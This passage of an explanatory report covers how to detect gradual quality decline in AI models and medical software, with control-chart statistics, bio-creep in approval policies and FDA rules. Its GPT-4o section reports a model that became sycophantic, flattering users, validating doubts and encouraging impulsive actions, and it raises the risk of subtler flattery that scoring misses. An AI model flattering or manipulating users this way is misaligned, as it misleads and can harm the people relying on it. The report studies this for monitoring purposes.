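Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic again found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use initially reproduced the problems. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes an account affiliated with the company as saying that the models had not regressed. As in 2025, these were step changes, but the case shows that successive small product changes can hurt quality even when nobody retrains the model.

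The 2026 faults also give some reason to doubt that the 2025 remedies were enough, but they don't test those remedies directly. The remedies mainly concerned the servers, and the 2026 faults were in the product built on top. This time Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, introduce risky changes gradually and have more employees use the public version. It also tested its automated code reviewer on the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This supports the plan to give the reviewer more code, but it is only one test on a bug Anthropic already knew about.

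Outside evidence is mixed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first. The audit measured this change in behaviour directly, whereas a test of final answers might miss it. InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who claimed that instructions to be brief remained after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user reported better results from a workaround, but it countered five habits at once, so the improvement does not show that the length limit caused the problem.

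### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is closer to the mechanism of drift, because it involved training on a proxy. OpenAI finished introducing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what each check had shown before the release:

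- **Offline tests**, which use prepared questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it.
- **Expert testers** did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because users responded positively to it. Adding users to the A/B test would only have strengthened the case for release. The expert testers gave a warning that was less precise than the test results but more relevant.

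The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI post, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The A/B tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were likely to favour the same agreeable answers that the training had rewarded.

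Besides the ratings, possible causes included the update's changes to memory and its fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but separate tests cannot show how changes interact, and ten changes form 45 pairs. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

The case is therefore good evidence that a model can get worse in a particular direction while the scores used to approve it improve. It is not evidence that such changes build up slowly over many releases, because this one came in a single update and was so noticeable that OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release.

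OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, to give more weight to expert testers, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback.

The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, contains some evidence that sycophancy decreased. On prepared conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These results concern the new training and do not show whether the new release procedure would stop another bad update.

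OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model's low score on prepared conversations is partly a measure of how well it learned to satisfy the scoring method. The results from real traffic are more persuasive, although OpenAI calls them preliminary. (In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company reports that a later update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%, but that is a different problem.)

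In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi agreed that sycophancy had changed but thought it "still isn't great". Another post with the same main title calls subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term but warns that training against the obvious kind may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing. If the scoring method also missed this flattery, the score would keep improving.

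## Outlier checks and the baseline they use

A team can check each new result and investigate any that is far from normal, instead of waiting for an average to move. How well this detects drift depends on what counts as normal. A check against performance at launch will eventually detect any loss that keeps growing, but a check against recent performance can miss a gradual loss because the baseline falls along with the system.

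### Three-sigma limits

The Shewhart chart is the usual way to apply the three-standard-deviation rule. It plots each result against a central line with a limit on either side. The SAS software manual page *The SHEWHART Procedure* defines the central line as the expected value when the process is "in statistical control", meaning that the process shows only its normal random variation.

In the running example, the central line is 90% and the lower limit is 87%. True accuracy at release t is 90 − 0.1t, so the chance of an alarm at that release is

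pₜ = Φ(0.1t − 3)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. To get the average run length, add up the probabilities that the chart is still silent before each release:

average run length = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

The sum is 18.5 releases, by which time accuracy has fallen by 1.85 points.

| Release | True accuracy | Chance of an alarm at this release | Chance of at least one alarm so far |
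|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 2% | 9% |
| 15 | 88.5% | 7% | 28% |
| 20 | 88.0% | 16% | 62% |
| 25 | 87.5% | 31% | 91% |
| 30 | 87.0% | 50% | 99% |

This is a respectable result for such a simple rule. The slope test described earlier has a 73% chance of detecting the decline at release 20, but it has a 5% chance of finding a trend where none exists. Over the same 20 releases, the lower limit alone has less than a 3% chance of a false alarm. If the drift were half as fast, the average wait would rise to about 31 releases, but accuracy would have fallen by only 1.5 points by then.

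The calculation assumes that the team knows the starting level exactly. If the team estimates that level from ten scores, the estimate will typically be off by 0.3 point, and this error will affect every later comparison. A baseline that is 0.3 point too low delays the alarm by about three releases.

The chart is much weaker against a loss that levels off. Quality Gurus' *Every control chart eventually gives you a signal*, a training page, gives an average run length of 155.2 for a shift of half a standard error. In the running example, a team releasing weekly would take three years on average to detect a permanent loss of half a point. The run length also varies a great deal. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* notes that the average is the mean of a geometric distribution, which describes the waiting time when the chance of an alarm is the same at every release. In one case in ten, the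 team would wait more than 350 releases, or almost seven years.

Alarms would then be only 2.4 times as frequent as false alarms in an unchanged system. A team might reasonably dismiss an alarm after running a few more tests and finding nothing unusual.

Many charts add further rules, and SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL* describes software that can apply eight of them. A common trend rule raises an alarm when six scores in a row all rise or all fall. Six independent scores from an unchanged system have a 1 in 720 chance of being in strictly falling order. With a downward drift of 0.1 point per score and noise of 1 point, the chance rises only to about 1 in 325, because noise in a single score can break the sequence. Charts that accumulate small deviations are better at detecting such slow declines.

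### A baseline that follows the system

If users start asking harder questions, scores will stay below a fixed baseline and the chart will keep raising alarms, even if the model is as good as ever. Teams therefore often compare each new score with the average of the last few.

Suppose the team uses the previous k scores. Their average age is (k + 1)/2 releases, so with a loss of d per release the new score is expected to be lower than the baseline by

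expected gap = d(k + 1)/2

Both the new score and the baseline contain noise, which gives the gap a standard deviation of

spread = σ√(1 + 1/k)

With k = 5, the expected gap is 0.3 point and the spread is 1.1 points. The lower limit is three spreads, or 3.3 points, below the baseline. The chance of an alarm is 0.3% per release, compared with 0.1% if accuracy were constant, and it stays at 0.3% however far accuracy falls. At that rate, an alarm occurs about once every 310 releases, or six years, and the model would lose 31 points in that time.

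The table extends the calculation to other baselines. Without drift, the average would be 740 releases per alarm in every row.

| Previous scores in the baseline | Expected gap (points) | Spread (points) | Releases per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 590 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 310 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 150 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 41 |
| 50 | 2.55 | 1.01 | 3 |

A moving baseline can detect steady drift if it reaches back far enough. But a baseline of 50 weekly releases covers almost a year and adapts slowly to changes in the world, so it loses most of the advantage of a moving baseline.

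Short moving baselines are better at detecting sudden losses, but only for the first few releases after the loss. After a permanent drop of 3 points, a check against a fixed baseline of 90% raises an alarm at half of all later releases. With a moving baseline of five scores, the chance of an alarm is 40% at the first release after the drop, 21% at the second and 9% at the third. After five releases, the baseline consists entirely of lower scores, so new scores no longer look low by comparison. In about two cases in five, the check never raises an alarm about the drop.

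Resetting the baseline at intervals has a similar effect. Suppose the team sets a new central line every quarter, after 13 releases, and measures it perfectly. Accuracy falls by 1.3 points in a quarter, and the chance of an alarm in that time is 18%. The team has a 44% chance of going a full year without an alarm, even though accuracy falls by more than 5 points over that year.

### Limits that widen with the trend

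Monitoring software may also recalculate the limits from recent data. The scores in the window then determine both the central line and the standard deviation, and a trend raises the standard deviation. For n scores with a steady drift, the expected sample variance is

expected variance = σ² + d²n(n + 1)/12

The variance estimated from the last 50 scores is 3.1 instead of 1, so the estimated standard deviation is about 1.8 points. The lower limit is then more than 5 points below the central line, while the newest score is expected to be only 2.55 points below it. The team would get an alarm about once every 200 releases, compared with once every three if it used the correct value of σ.

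A longer window makes this worse. For large n, the drift dominates the standard deviation, which approaches dn/√12. Three standard deviations are then about 0.87dn, but the expected gap is only about 0.5dn, so the limit grows faster with n than the gap does. With a window of the last 100 scores, the check would raise an alarm less than once in 10,000 releases.

The team can avoid the widening by estimating σ from the differences between neighbouring scores, as the Allan variance does, but the central line will still follow the decline.

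### Bio-creep in drug trials

Decisions, as well as calculations, can move a baseline. Each time a team approves a new release by comparing it with the current one, the approved release becomes the standard for the next comparison. Drug researchers call the resulting decline bio-creep.

The problem comes from non-inferiority trials. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug may be cheaper or easier to take, and it only has to be nearly as effective. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept. The drug passes if the data rule out a larger loss with enough confidence.

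Suppose the first drug helps 80% of patients, a placebo helps 60% and the margin is 5 percentage points. If each new drug is compared with the one before and is 2.5 points worse, every new drug is within the margin. The eighth successor helps 60% of patients, the same as the placebo.

The same would happen in the running example if the team required 95% confidence that a release was no more than 5 points worse than its predecessor. With each release tested on its own 900 questions, a release would pass if it scored at most 2.7 points below its predecessor. A release that is really 0.1 point worse would pass about 97% of the time. After 50 such releases the model would have lost 5 points, and the next release would still have a 97% chance of passing. If the team compared every release with the original instead, a release would have a 50% chance of failing once accuracy had fallen by 2.7 points.

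### Approval policies for medical software

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem for medical software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They take the term bio-creep from Fleming's 2008 article on non-inferiority trials. They argue that the risk is greater for software because companies can change it easily and quickly. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to make changes that don't help patients. For example, constantly changing a product makes it hard for competitors to compare their own products with it.

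The simulations concern software that decides whether a patient has a disease. Its performance is measured by sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable relative to an earlier version if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises. Allowing a small loss makes sense because an update that greatly improves one measure may slightly lower the other.

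Feng and colleagues compared six policies.

| Policy | Updates it approves |
|---|---|
| Blind | All of them |
| Fixed | None |
| Baseline | Those that pass a test against the original version |
| Reset | Those that pass a test against the version now in use |
| BAC | Those that pass against every version approved so far, with a limit on the total risk of error |
| BABR | As BAC, but with a larger allowance for error after proven improvements |

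Baseline and Reset test each update at the 5% level, so an unacceptable update has at most about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes rises with the number submitted. If a manufacturer submits 20 unacceptable updates and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

BAC, named after the Bad Approval Count, limits the accumulated risk. It counts an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable relative to any previously approved version, and keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window at or below a chosen value. The simulations used an allowance of 0.2 bad approvals per 15-period window. Testing each new proposal uses part of that allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. If 15 proposals shared it equally, each would be tested at about the 1.3% significance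 level. With an endless window, the allowance would never be restored, so the policy would eventually approve almost nothing.

Testing against many earlier versions does not use more of the allowance. The policy runs the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. A bad update can get through only if it passes the first comparison it ought to fail, so the risk of error for the whole series is no greater than for that one test.

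BABR (Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios) divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark. A manufacturer that makes real improvements can therefore take more risks. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate its approvals by repeatedly switching between two equally acceptable versions.

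### How small trade-offs add up

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues tried to produce bio-creep on purpose. Each proposed update was worse than the current version by half the margin, 2.5 points, on one measure and better by a quarter of the margin, 1.25 points, on the other. The measure that got worse alternated. Two successive updates therefore change each measure by

−2.5 + 1.25 = −1.25 points

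The table adds up the changes since the original version for the case where every update gains approval.

| Update | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity | Acceptable relative to the previous version? | Acceptable relative to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.50 | +1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 | Yes | No |
| 3 | −3.75 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −2.50 | −2.50 | Yes | No |
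| 8 | −5.00 | −5.00 | Yes | No |

After the second update, the software is worse than the original on both measures. A policy that compares each update only with the previous version cannot detect this, because each update improved at least one measure. Comparing the second update with the original rules it out because neither measure has improved, even though both losses are well within the margin.

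The results agree with this arithmetic. Over 200 periods, Reset approved an average of about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by about 7 points. Nine updates that followed the pattern exactly would have lowered each by about 5.6 points. BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost at most 1.1 points on either measure. Neither made a bad approval in any of the 50 simulated histories. Baseline did almost as well, with a loss of about 1 point.

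Comparing each update with all approved versions would limit the damage even if updates did not have to improve anything. Apart from errors in the tests, the software could fall at most one margin below its best approved level. Under Reset, it could fall by up to one margin with each update, with no limit on the total. The manufacturer would have to keep the old versions and run them on current patients to make the comparison.

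### When a fixed baseline does badly

Another simulation reversed the ranking of Baseline and Reset. The proposed versions improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of getting worse and ten of getting better. The original version had a sensitivity of 69.7%. After 100 periods, the version in use had an average sensitivity of 80.1% under Reset, 79.9% under BAC and BABR, and 74.9% under Baseline.

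Baseline failed because it compared each update with the original version, which had become too easy to beat. Once sensitivity has reached 80%, an update that lowers it to 75% is still clearly better than the original, so Baseline approves it. Reset compares the update with the current version and rejects it. On average, Baseline approved 42 updates and Reset fewer than three.

Reset did well here partly because sensitivity and specificity fell together. A worse version improved on neither measure, so it failed the comparison with the current one. In the other simulation, deliberate trade-offs had allowed bad updates to pass Reset.

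A fixed chart has the same weakness. If the team in the running example improved its model from 90% to 95% and the model then drifted down by 0.1 point per release, it could lose 5 points before returning to the central line.

Feng and colleagues also measured cumulative utility, their term for average performance over the whole period. It reflects both the delay in approving good updates and the harm from bad ones. The table shows cumulative utility for sensitivity, in per cent. The policies ranked in much the same order for specificity.

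| Policy | Steady deterioration | Improvement, then ups and downs | Retraining on more data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | — | 76.2 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Reset | 76.1 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | 78.1 | 76.6 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| BAC | 78.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 78.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 75.7 |
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

Feng and colleagues describe Baseline as the worst policy in the second column, but Blind and Fixed had lower utility. Baseline was the worst of the four policies that test updates. (They left Blind out of the first column because it eventually approved a completely uninformative model.)

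No policy is best throughout, because approving nothing works best when every proposal does harm and approving everything works best when most proposals are improvements. BAC and BABR were never the best, but only they stayed close to the better of Reset and Baseline in both of the first two columns. When proposals were improving, their caution lowered their scores by about 2 points compared with Baseline. This loss came mainly from delay, since all the policies except Fixed had reached nearly the same level by the end of those simulations.

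The simulations show how the policies behave when proposed updates follow a chosen pattern, but not how often real manufacturers' updates follow it. The mathematical guarantee for BAC and BABR also assumes that patients and data sources stay the same. Feng and colleagues tested changing conditions that made inferior updates temporarily look better than the current version. BAC approved some of these updates, and average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original version.

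Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot limit errors indefinitely without greatly reducing cumulative utility. They suggest that anyone who wants both permanent protection and fast approval of good updates could use an automatic policy for routine changes and have human experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

### The FDA's rules for planned changes

Feng and colleagues wrote in response to a 2019 discussion paper by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Until then, the FDA had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls the regulator's dilemma the "update problem". If regulators allow a medical system to keep learning, it may develop new risks after approval, but if they insist on a locked version, patients lose the benefit of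 later improvements. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* describes the FDA's 2021 action plan as welcome but not yet a full solution to the problem.

The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release updates that follow the plan without a new application for each one. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI, replacing a December 2024 edition.

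In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends testing each modified device against both the original device and the last modified version. Manufacturers should also describe the cumulative effect of all their planned changes. They should not release an update that fails its predefined criteria unless they can trace the failure to a cause outside the plan and repeat the test. Jha reports in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that in the 2025 edition the FDA also asks for a comparison with the original version.

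The two comparisons combine Baseline and Reset, which would have stopped the decline in both simulations, but they can still allow a larger decline than BAC would. Suppose a device improves from 70% to 80% sensitivity and then loses 2.5 points with each update. If the manufacturer's criteria allow a loss of up to 5 points in either comparison, every update passes the comparison with the previous version, and the device can fall to 65% before it fails the comparison with the original. Comparison with all approved versions would stop the decline at 75%. An appendix to the 2024 edition asks manufacturers how they will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version". This could include the best earlier version, but the guidance is not binding and lets manufacturers set the margin in their plans.

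US law also fixes a baseline for new devices. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, known as the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower the standard for new devices by gradually updating an old one. The updated device can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has reviewed and cleared a later 510(k) application that includes the changes.

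Other regulators are taking up the idea. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on such plans for software, to harmonise the rules between countries.

Generative AI makes it harder to tell when a device has been updated. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on it (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognises in its discussion paper that these devices can change through their prompts, retrieval methods or underlying model. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

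National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither guidance nor policy. The article adds that manufacturers may need to monitor both their own model and the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a device is built. If another company supplies the foundation model and changes it, the device can get worse without a new release from the manufacturer, so a rule that compares versions only at each release would not run when that change happens.

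## Charts that accumulate small deviations

A three-sigma check tests each score separately, so a long run of scores slightly below 90% doesn't trigger it unless one falls below 87%. Other charts accumulate evidence across releases. E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in 1954, and Roberts described the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959.

### The cumulative sum

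Let xₜ be the shortfall of release t, which in the running example is 90 minus its score. The CUSUM for losses starts at zero and follows the rule

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k at every release tends to shrink the sum while accuracy is unchanged. The floor at zero stops a run of good scores from offsetting later losses. A second sum with the signs reversed can detect improvements. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations, which here means 0.5 and 5 points. The Page–Hinkley test for streams of model errors is closely related.

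*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) uses 19 simulated values whose mean shifts by about one standard deviation after the tenth. If we treat each value as one release's shortfall in accuracy, measured in points, the data describe a model that permanently loses about 1 point after release 10. The table starts at release 7, when the sum is zero.

| Release | Score (%) | Shortfall | Shortfall − 0.5 | CUSUM |
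|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 90.6 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 9 | 89.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90.9 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 11 | 88.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 87.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 89.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 88.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 88.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes at release 16, although no score has fallen below 87%. The sum was last zero at release 10, which in this case dates the change correctly. The average shortfall since then is 1.35 points, more than the loss of about 1 point built into the data. Such estimates tend to be too high because scores that are low by chance help to trigger the alarm.

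If accuracy settles at a loss smaller than the allowance k, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and an alarm occurs only after a chance run of low scores. Lucas and Saccucci give an average of 139 observations before an alarm for a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation. In the running example, accuracy drifts steadily, and the expected shortfall exceeds k from release 6 onwards. Without noise, the sum would pass 5 at release 15.

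A team can also start the sum at h/2 instead of zero, for example after a repair that may not have worked. If a loss of one standard deviation is present from the start, this shortens the average wait for an alarm from 10.4 observations to 6.4. The average run length to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

### Likelihood and optimality

The allowance comes from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a score is after a loss of size δ with how probable it is if nothing has changed. With normal noise, its logarithm is

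log-likelihood ratio = (δ/σ²) × (xₜ − δ/2)

For a loss of 1 point and noise of 1 point, the log-likelihood ratio for each score is xₜ − 0.5, which is what the CUSUM adds at each release. The best allowance is therefore half the loss the team wants to detect. If the scores are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add up. Resetting the sum at zero has the same effect as trying every starting date for the loss and keeping the one that gives the largest sum. A sum of 5 means that, with that starting date, the scores are e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under a 1-point loss as under no loss.

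The threshold limits false alarms, but crossing it does not make the odds of a real loss 148 to 1, because the chart keeps trying new starting dates. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, Lorden showed that a threshold of log γ on the summed log-likelihood ratio guarantees an average run length of at least γ before a false alarm. The guaranteed average here is 148 releases, but the actual average is about 930 for the sum that detects losses, or 465 with both sums running.

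In 1971, Lorden asked which rule has the shortest delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable starting time after the least favourable earlier scores. He compared only rules with an average run length to false alarm of at least γ. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) gives his lower bound, which applies as γ becomes very large:

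delay ≈ log γ / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. For a step of size δ in the mean of normal data, D is δ²/(2σ²). Lorden proved that the CUSUM reaches this bound in the limit, and in 1986 Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ.

The bound implies that false alarms can be reduced with little extra delay. Doubling γ adds log 2/D to the delay, which is 1.4 releases for a loss of one standard deviation and 5.5 for a loss half that size. The bound is only a rough estimate of the delay itself at ordinary false-alarm rates. For γ = 930 and a loss of one standard deviation, it gives 13.7 releases, whereas the CUSUM takes 10.4.

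The proofs assume that observations are independent and, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, that the distributions before and after the change are known. In practice, this means the change must be a step of known size from a known level. Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998, but only for very rare false alarms and only if the analyst knows how each observation depends on the earlier ones. The optimality also assumes no knowledge of when a change may occur. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) suggests that a method with better information about the possible times could outperform the CUSUM. A team that tests each release several times has this information, because the effect of retraining can begin only with a new release.

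### The exponentially weighted average

An EWMA chart gives a weight λ to the newest score and 1 − λ to the previous average:

zₜ = λyₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

The average starts at the target, here 90%. A score that is j releases old has weight λ(1 − λ)ʲ, so old scores fade but never disappear. If the noise is independent, the variance of the average is

variance of zₜ = σ² × λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ)

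The last factor soon approaches 1. With λ = 0.1 and noise of 1 point, the standard deviation settles at 0.23 points. Limits set at 2.7 times that value lie 0.62 points either side of 90%. *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024), the manual of a software library for such charts, gives this design an average run length to false alarm of about 369. Three-sigma limits on single scores give nearly the same figure, 370, so the comparison is fair.

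Under a steady loss of d per release, the average is expected to be below the target by

d × [t − (1 − λ)(1 − (1 − λ)ᵗ)/λ]

At release 13 this is 0.63 point, just outside the limit. By then true accuracy has fallen by 1.3 points, so the average shows only half the loss. The average run length in Knoth's manual is also 13.0 releases, compared with 18.5 for the lower three-sigma limit.

The chart detects the drift despite its lag because averaging has halved the visible loss but divided the noise by more than four. If the team plotted the average but kept the limits at 3 points, the expected path would not cross them until release 39. If the team kept recalculating the central line from recent scores, the line would fall along with the average. The team can therefore use an average to detect drift as long as it compares the average with a fixed target and sets the limits by the average's own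 standard error. Even a plain moving average of ten scores would work. Its standard error is 0.32 point, so limits at three standard errors are 0.95 point from the target, and the expected path reaches them at release 14.

The best weight depends on the size of the change. For an average of 500 observations before a false alarm, Lucas and Saccucci recommend a weight of 0.05 for a step of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation and about 0.36 for two. Small weights smooth more but make the average slower to reverse direction. If the average is near the upper limit when a loss of one standard deviation begins, one of their EWMA designs takes 13.3 observations on average to detect it, instead of 10.1. The CUSUM avoids this extra delay because its sum cannot fall below zero, and its average of 10.4 observations is already the worst case.

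Smoothing the average a second or third time does not help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines charts that do this, called double and triple EWMAs, and finds that an ordinary EWMA detects a change sooner when the change follows a long stable period. The newer charts look competitive mainly in comparisons where the change is present from the first observation.

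### How much the charts gain

In a common comparison, a CUSUM chart takes an average of 38 observations to detect a loss of half a standard deviation, while a chart with three-sigma limits takes 155. This understates the difference, because the CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, averaging one every 465 observations rather than one every 370. If the three-sigma limits are widened to 3.07 standard deviations, both charts have the same false alarm rate, but the chart with the wider limits then takes an average of 189 observations to detect the loss.

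The next table compares these wider limits with an EWMA of weight 0.133, also set to 465. The waits for single results after a step follow from the normal distribution, and the EWMA's waits come from Lucas and Saccucci. The drift figures come from *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991), whose run lengths Knoth reprints. Changes are in standard deviations, which equal percentage points in the running example.

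| Change | Single results | EWMA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.25 | 350 | 116 | 3.0 |
| Step of 0.5 | 189 | 33 | 5.7 |
| Step of 1 | 52 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Step of 2 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Step of 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Drift of 0.01 per observation | 96 | 54 | 1.8 |
| Drift of 0.1 per observation | 19.1 | 13.1 | 1.5 |
| Drift of 1 per observation | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Accumulating charts have a large advantage for small, permanent steps because they combine evidence from successive releases, while a single-result check has the same small chance of detecting the step at every release. Under a trend that never ends, the loss eventually becomes large enough for any check against a fixed target to detect, so the EWMA raises the alarm only about six releases earlier in the running example. Those six releases have the largest losses, however, so the earlier alarm roughly halves the shortfall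 accumulated by the time of detection.

Checking each result on its own is better for detecting large, sudden losses. A team can detect both these and small, persistent deviations by adding wide single-result limits to an EWMA chart. Lucas and Saccucci suggest setting the limits at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations so that they cause few extra false alarms.

Adding rules about runs of scores can also improve a single-result chart. SAS's *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts* notes that this makes the CUSUM's advantage less pronounced. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* reports that such rules can cut the wait to detect a one-sigma step from 44 observations to about ten, but greatly increase the rate of false alarms. Aerne and colleagues widened the limits to compensate. Their best rule, which signals when four out of five scores fall well to one side of the target, then took 15.5 observations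 to detect a drift of 0.1, still more than the EWMA took.

A team could also ask nine times as many questions, 8,100 per release, which would cut the standard error to a third of a point and put the three-sigma limit 1 point below the target. A single-result check would then raise an alarm after about eight releases. That is sooner than the EWMA with 900 questions, but it would take about 65,000 questions in total, compared with fewer than 12,000 for the EWMA. Lucas and Saccucci point out that extra samples reduce only the variation within a batch, and many processes also vary from one batch to the next. Retraining may likewise add random variation to each release, which can be reduced by averaging over releases but not by asking more questions.

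### Charts designed for trends

A CUSUM tuned to detect a step is not optimal for a trend, in which the loss keeps changing. Gan calculated run lengths for a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8. This chart takes 15 observations to detect a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per observation, 52 to detect a drift of 0.01 and 187 to detect a drift of 0.001. In the running example, accuracy would have fallen by about 1.4, 0.5 and 0.2 points respectively by the time the chart raised an alarm. Slower drift therefore takes longer to detect but lowers accuracy less before the alarm.

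Zou, Liu and Wang compared several allowances in 2009. The table gives their run lengths, as reprinted by Knoth, for CUSUM charts that detect changes in one direction only. All three charts have an average run length to false alarm of about 1,730.

| Drift per observation | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 62 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
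| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

The choice of allowance hardly matters at the drift rate in the running example. A chart with the largest allowance takes 37% longer than one with the smallest to detect much slower drift, but it detects very fast drift sooner.

Generalised likelihood-ratio (GLR) charts avoid choosing the size of the change in advance by estimating it from the data. To look for a step, the chart takes the last m scores, for every possible m, and adds up their shortfalls. If the sum is S, the best-fitting loss is S/m, and the log-likelihood ratio for that loss is

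S²/(2mσ²)

The chart raises an alarm when the log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold b for any m, or equivalently when S exceeds σ√(2bm), which traces a parabola as m grows. At release 16 of the worked run, the best fit is a loss of 1.35 points over the last six releases, with a log-likelihood ratio of 8.1²/12 = 5.5. The CUSUM, which assumes a loss of exactly 1 point, was at 5.1. A fitted loss always matches the data at least as well as an assumed one, even when there is only noise, so a GLR chart needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

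A GLR chart can fit a trend instead. For each possible starting date, it numbers the later releases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on and assumes that the loss grows in proportion to i. The log-likelihood ratio becomes

(Σ i × xᵢ)² / (2σ² × Σ i²)

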